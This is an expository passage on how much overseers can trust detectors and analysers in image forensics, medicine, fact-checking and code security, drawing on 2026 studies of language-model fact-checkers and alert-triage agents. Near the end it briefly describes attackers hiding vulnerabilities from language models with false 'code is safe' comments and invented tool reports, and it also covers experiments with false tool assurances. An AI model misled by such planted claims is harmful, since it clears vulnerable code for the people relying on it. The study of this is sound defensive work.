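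In medicine, some diagnoses can be checked sooner than others. A biopsy can show within days whether a suspicious mammogram finding is cancer, but doctors seldom order one after a clean reading, so a missed cancer may be discovered only years later. A hospital that learns mainly from biopsies has the same problem as a news desk that investigates only the pictures its detector flags. No laboratory test can establish whether someone has autism, so the diagnosis used as the standard is itself a clinical judgement.

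### When a correct report about pixels misleads

Fact-checkers often have to judge a picture and its caption together. A genuine photograph of a flood is misleading if the caption gives the wrong year, and the pixels will contain no sign of the error. *Fact or Fake?* (Sagar, Bennamoun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether image detectors help with such claims.

Their fact-checking system works in two stages. A language model first gathers evidence about the text and the picture, using tools such as web search and image analysis. It stops when its score for the quality of the search, multiplied by its confidence in the evidence, passes a threshold. Two language models then debate the claim, one as sceptic and one as supporter, and a third decides. In a second version, the evidence also includes an image detector's verdict and confidence from the start.

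The table gives F1 scores for two collections of claims.

| Method | MMFakeBench | DGM4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five image detectors, each alone | 0.26 to 0.53 | 0.33 to 0.49 |
| Fact-checking system | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Fact-checking system with detector output | 0.74 | 0.51 |

Adding the detector made the system worse on both collections. On MMFakeBench, accuracy fell from 82% to 76%.

Accuracy alone makes one detector, FatFormer, look better than it is. It was right on 79% of MMFakeBench, close to the full system's 82%, but its recall was only 0.53. The recall figures appear to be averages over true and false claims, so a program that gave every claim the same label would score 0.50.

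Sagar and colleagues attribute the harm to the kinds of false claims in MMFakeBench. Most involve distorted text, a reused photograph, or a mismatch between picture and caption, and only a minority involve altered pixels. A detector that labels an unaltered photograph genuine is correct, but the fact-checking system may treat that verdict as support for the false claim.

The invented detector from earlier, which flags 95% of fakes and 5% of genuine pictures inside its domain, shows how large this mistake can be. Suppose half of all claims are false, and one false claim in five uses a fake picture, while true claims always use genuine ones. Then

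probability of a clean result if the claim is true = 0.95

probability of a clean result if the claim is false = 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.77

likelihood ratio in favour of the claim = 0.95 ÷ 0.77 ≈ 1.2

A clean result should raise the probability that the claim is true from 50% to 55%. An overseer would reach 95% if it mistakenly treated the detector's ratio of 19 in favour of a genuine picture as a ratio in favour of a true claim.

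An alarm is more useful in this example. It is 4.6 times as likely for a false claim as for a true one, which raises the probability that the claim is false to 82%. The experiment therefore doesn't show that fact-checkers should ignore detectors. A system that gave almost no weight to clean results and much more to alarms might do better than the one Sagar and colleagues tested. They recommend using detector output only as an optional hint, which would still allow this weighting.

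Detectors also make the more familiar mistake of misjudging the pixels. In one case, a face had been swapped so skilfully that the detector classified the picture as real with high confidence. The system counted this result as evidence and, because of it, stopped examining the picture early. The text was accurate, both debaters cited the detector, and the final verdict was "real".

An overseer can know in advance that a pixel detector doesn't check captions, because the tool is designed to examine pixels. But the overseer can't tell from an ordinary-looking photograph whether the deception is in the pixels or the caption. Adding more pixel detectors doesn't help with deceptive captions, since none of them check captions.

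Some claims are quick to settle. Sagar and colleagues' system confirmed a picture of George W. Bush watching the election results on 7 November 2000 by finding news descriptions and stock-image records of the event. Such records may not exist for a picture from an anonymous account in a war zone.

### Sorting the alerts of code analysers

Static analysers search code for faults without running it, and many of their alerts are false. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, give the example of a small Java program that stores a user's input under one key and a fixed, safe value under another, then retrieves the safe value and uses it in a system command. Two analysers, CodeQL and Semgrep, wrongly warned that an attacker could control the command. They had tracked the user's input into the store but had not tracked which value the program retrieved.

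Xiong and Zhang ran four analysers on the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java programs, of which 1,415 contain a real fault. Of the 1,325 harmless programs, 98.3% were flagged by at least one analyser. The researchers then asked language-model agents to read the code and decide which alerts were real. The best combination, SWE-agent running Claude Sonnet 4, reduced the share of harmless programs flagged to 6.3%.

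It also dismissed 314 of the 1,411 real faults it examined, or 22%. The losses depended heavily on the kind of fault.

| Kind of fault | Programs with a real fault | Share dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 246 | 0.4% |
| SQL injection | 272 | 1.1% |
| Command injection | 126 | 2.4% |
| Missing secure-cookie flag | 36 | 50.0% |
| Trust boundary violation | 83 | 77.1% |
| Weak cryptography | 130 | 77.2% |
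| Weak hashing | 129 | 84.5% |

In the first three kinds, an attacker's input reaches a place where it can do harm, and the agent can trace its path through the code. Weak hashing has no such path, so the agent has to know that an algorithm is too weak for its purpose. It sometimes dismissed the alert as being about good practice rather than an exploitable fault.

This domain of competence is unusually easy to identify because the analyser's alerts include the kind of fault. The last four kinds in the table account for about 289 of the 314 lost faults. Suppose a gate let the agent dismiss only alerts about the first three kinds and two similar ones, LDAP and XPath injection, and sent all other alerts to a person. The system would lose about 7 of the 686 real faults of those five kinds, which also include 618 of the 1,325 harmless programs. This estimate is optimistic, since the rule was chosen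 after seeing the results, and the programs are artificial.

Results on real projects varied more. On alerts from established Java projects, GPT-5 with the OpenHands agent program recognised 93.3% of the false alarms, the highest rate in that test, but dismissed 12 of 18 real faults. Claude Sonnet 4 with the same program recognised 67.7% of the false alarms and dismissed 2 of 19 real faults. Judging an agent therefore requires knowing how many real faults it dismisses as well as how many false alarms it removes.

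A third test used 50 alerts from C and C++ projects with vulnerabilities more recent than Claude Sonnet 4's training data. With SWE-agent, the model recognised 21 of 22 false alarms and dismissed 1 of 28 real faults. With a single prompt, it recognised only 8 of the false alarms, and it did no better when it received all the files the agent had read. Looking things up step by step evidently mattered more than the amount of code the model received.

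Analysers share some blind spots, but the overlap in their false alarms makes these look more common than they are. CodeQL, Semgrep and a third analyser, SonarQube, all flagged the same 710 harmless programs, which Xiong and Zhang take as a sign of common blind spots. But they flagged 68%, 75% and 95% of the harmless programs respectively, so all three would have flagged about 640 of the same programs even if their errors were unrelated. The example with the two keys is better evidence of a shared blind spot, because CodeQL and Semgrep went wrong there for the same reason.

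### What it costs to dismiss an alert

Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, studied 433 alerts from the advertising software of Tencent, a large Chinese technology company. Reviewers had judged 328 of them false and 105 real. Each alert takes a person 10 to 20 minutes, whereas the language-model methods took 2 to 110 seconds and cost at most 12 cents per alert.

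With a basic prompt, four language models removed only 26% to 52% of the false alarms. LLM4PFA uses program analysis to work out the conditions under which the program could reach the suspect line, then uses the model to assess whether those conditions can occur together. With this method, the models removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms, but also 12% to 25% of the real faults.

With LLM4PFA, Claude Opus 4 removed about 309 false alarms and dismissed 13 real faults, while GPT-4o removed about 322 and dismissed 26. Using GPT-4o would save two to four more hours of review but miss 13 more faults. Du and colleagues recommend Claude or DeepSeek-R1, which kept 88% and 86% of the real faults, because companies usually care more about missed faults than wasted reviews.

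### Why an assurance can be worse than an alarm

An analyser may also report that code is safe, for instance that the program checks a number before using it. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested how language models treat such assurances. They used C and C++ functions with a known vulnerability and the repaired version of each. Their own analyser wrote notes about the code, and they replaced some of these with false notes that a vulnerable function had the check it lacked or that a repaired function was missing a check.

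The model deepseek-chat recognised 64% of vulnerable functions when given false assurances, compared with 75% when given true notes about the same operations. False alarms raised the share of repaired functions it cleared from 67% with true notes to 79%, the opposite of the intended effect. Across eleven configurations of language models, false assurances lowered vulnerability detection by up to 19 points, while false alarms never significantly lowered accuracy.

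Liu and Gao suggest that the difference arises because a false alarm about a missing check leads the model to inspect the line in question, where it finds the check, while a false assurance makes it less likely to inspect the code. Deepseek-chat disputed the false note in 80% of its answers after a false alarm, but in only 28% after a false assurance. When a separate prompt told it to verify each claim, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it could usually find the error when prompted to check.

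The pattern has exceptions. The model qwen-plus disputed false assurances slightly more often than false alarms, and models that call nearly every function vulnerable have little room to change their answers in either direction. Still, the face-swap case in fact-checking fits the same explanation, because there too a report that nothing was wrong ended the search.

Instructions did not reliably fix the problem. In a first experiment, deepseek-chat's accuracy on vulnerable functions with false assurances rose from 64% to 82% when the instructions presented the assurances as claims to verify. On new functions, it rose only from 38% to 45%, a difference that could have been due to chance.

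Checking the notes in a separate call to the model worked better. The first call compared each note with the code, and the second judged the function after receiving a list of the notes that the code contradicted. In a test on 300 new pairs of functions, with the method and hypothesis fixed beforehand, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 54% to 66% without lowering it when the notes were true. For qwen-plus, the 6-point gain was not statistically significant, and the 5-point drop in accuracy on vulnerable functions with true notes could also have been chance.

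This remedy depends on the model being able to read the function and see whether a check is there. In other fields, the model often can't verify a tool's report so directly. It can't confirm a detector's report about sensor noise by looking at the photograph, or confirm an X-ray finding that it lacks the skill to see.

### Where the analogy breaks

The table sets the three fields beside image forensics.

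| Question | Image forensics | Medicine | Fact-checking | Code security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What limits the tool? | Kind of forgery, generator, compression | Kind of question, patients, equipment | Whether the falsehood is in the pixels | Kind of fault, complexity of the code |
| Can the overseer see a case outside the limits? | A missing face, yes; a new generator, often not | The kind of question, yes; an unfamiliar population, often not | The tool's purpose, yes; where the deception lies, often not | Often, because the alert names the kind of fault |
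| Do tools share errors? | Yes, for instance after heavy compression | Yes, in the chest X-ray test | Yes, pixel detectors all miss false captions | Yes, though high alarm rates exaggerate the overlap |
| How soon is the truth known? | When someone finds the original, if ever | Days to years | Minutes to never | Seconds for some faults; others need a judgement |

In all four fields, a tool's average accuracy hides large differences between kinds of case, and several tools can be wrong at once. The fields differ most in how quickly an overseer can find out that a tool was wrong.

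Code has the advantage that someone can often run it. In one of Xiong and Zhang's examples, a dangerous line would run only if (7 × 18) + 106 were 200 or less. The agent calculated the sum, 232, and correctly dismissed the alert. In four of the 256 successful cases that Xiong and Zhang examined, the agent tried to run a small Java program that reproduced the suspicious logic. These attempts failed because the test environment had no Java compiler, so the study doesn't show how much such runs would help.

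A test run can confirm a fault if an input crashes the program, but it can't rule one out, because the next input may trigger the fault even after a thousand haven't. A program with weak hashing runs normally, so whether the alert is right depends on what the hash protects. The faults that the agent dismissed most often are therefore among those that a test run is least able to confirm or rule out.

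People can also learn a tool's reliability more easily when they can check its answers quickly. Methods that update a reliability estimate after each outcome could work well for reproducible code faults, because a developer can test many in a day. A hospital may need months to collect as many confirmed diagnoses, and by then the tool or the scanner may have changed.

The fields also differ in whether people try to make the tool fail. A forger can switch to a generator that detectors don't recognise, whereas a tumour doesn't adapt to the model that looks for it. Liu and Gao cite earlier work in which attackers hid vulnerabilities from language models by adding comments that falsely claimed the code was safe, including invented tool reports. When people have a reason to deceive a tool, its good record on past cases is weaker evidence about the next one.

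Test collections also make each field look more settled than it is. Du and colleagues left out alerts on which Tencent's reviewers couldn't reach a conclusion, and for the rest they took the reviewers' judgement as the truth rather than the result of a test run. Collections of fact-checked claims likewise contain only claims that somebody settled or deliberately made up. The measured error rates may therefore be too low for the cases where an overseer most needs help, and for some of those cases nobody will ever find out whether the tool was right.
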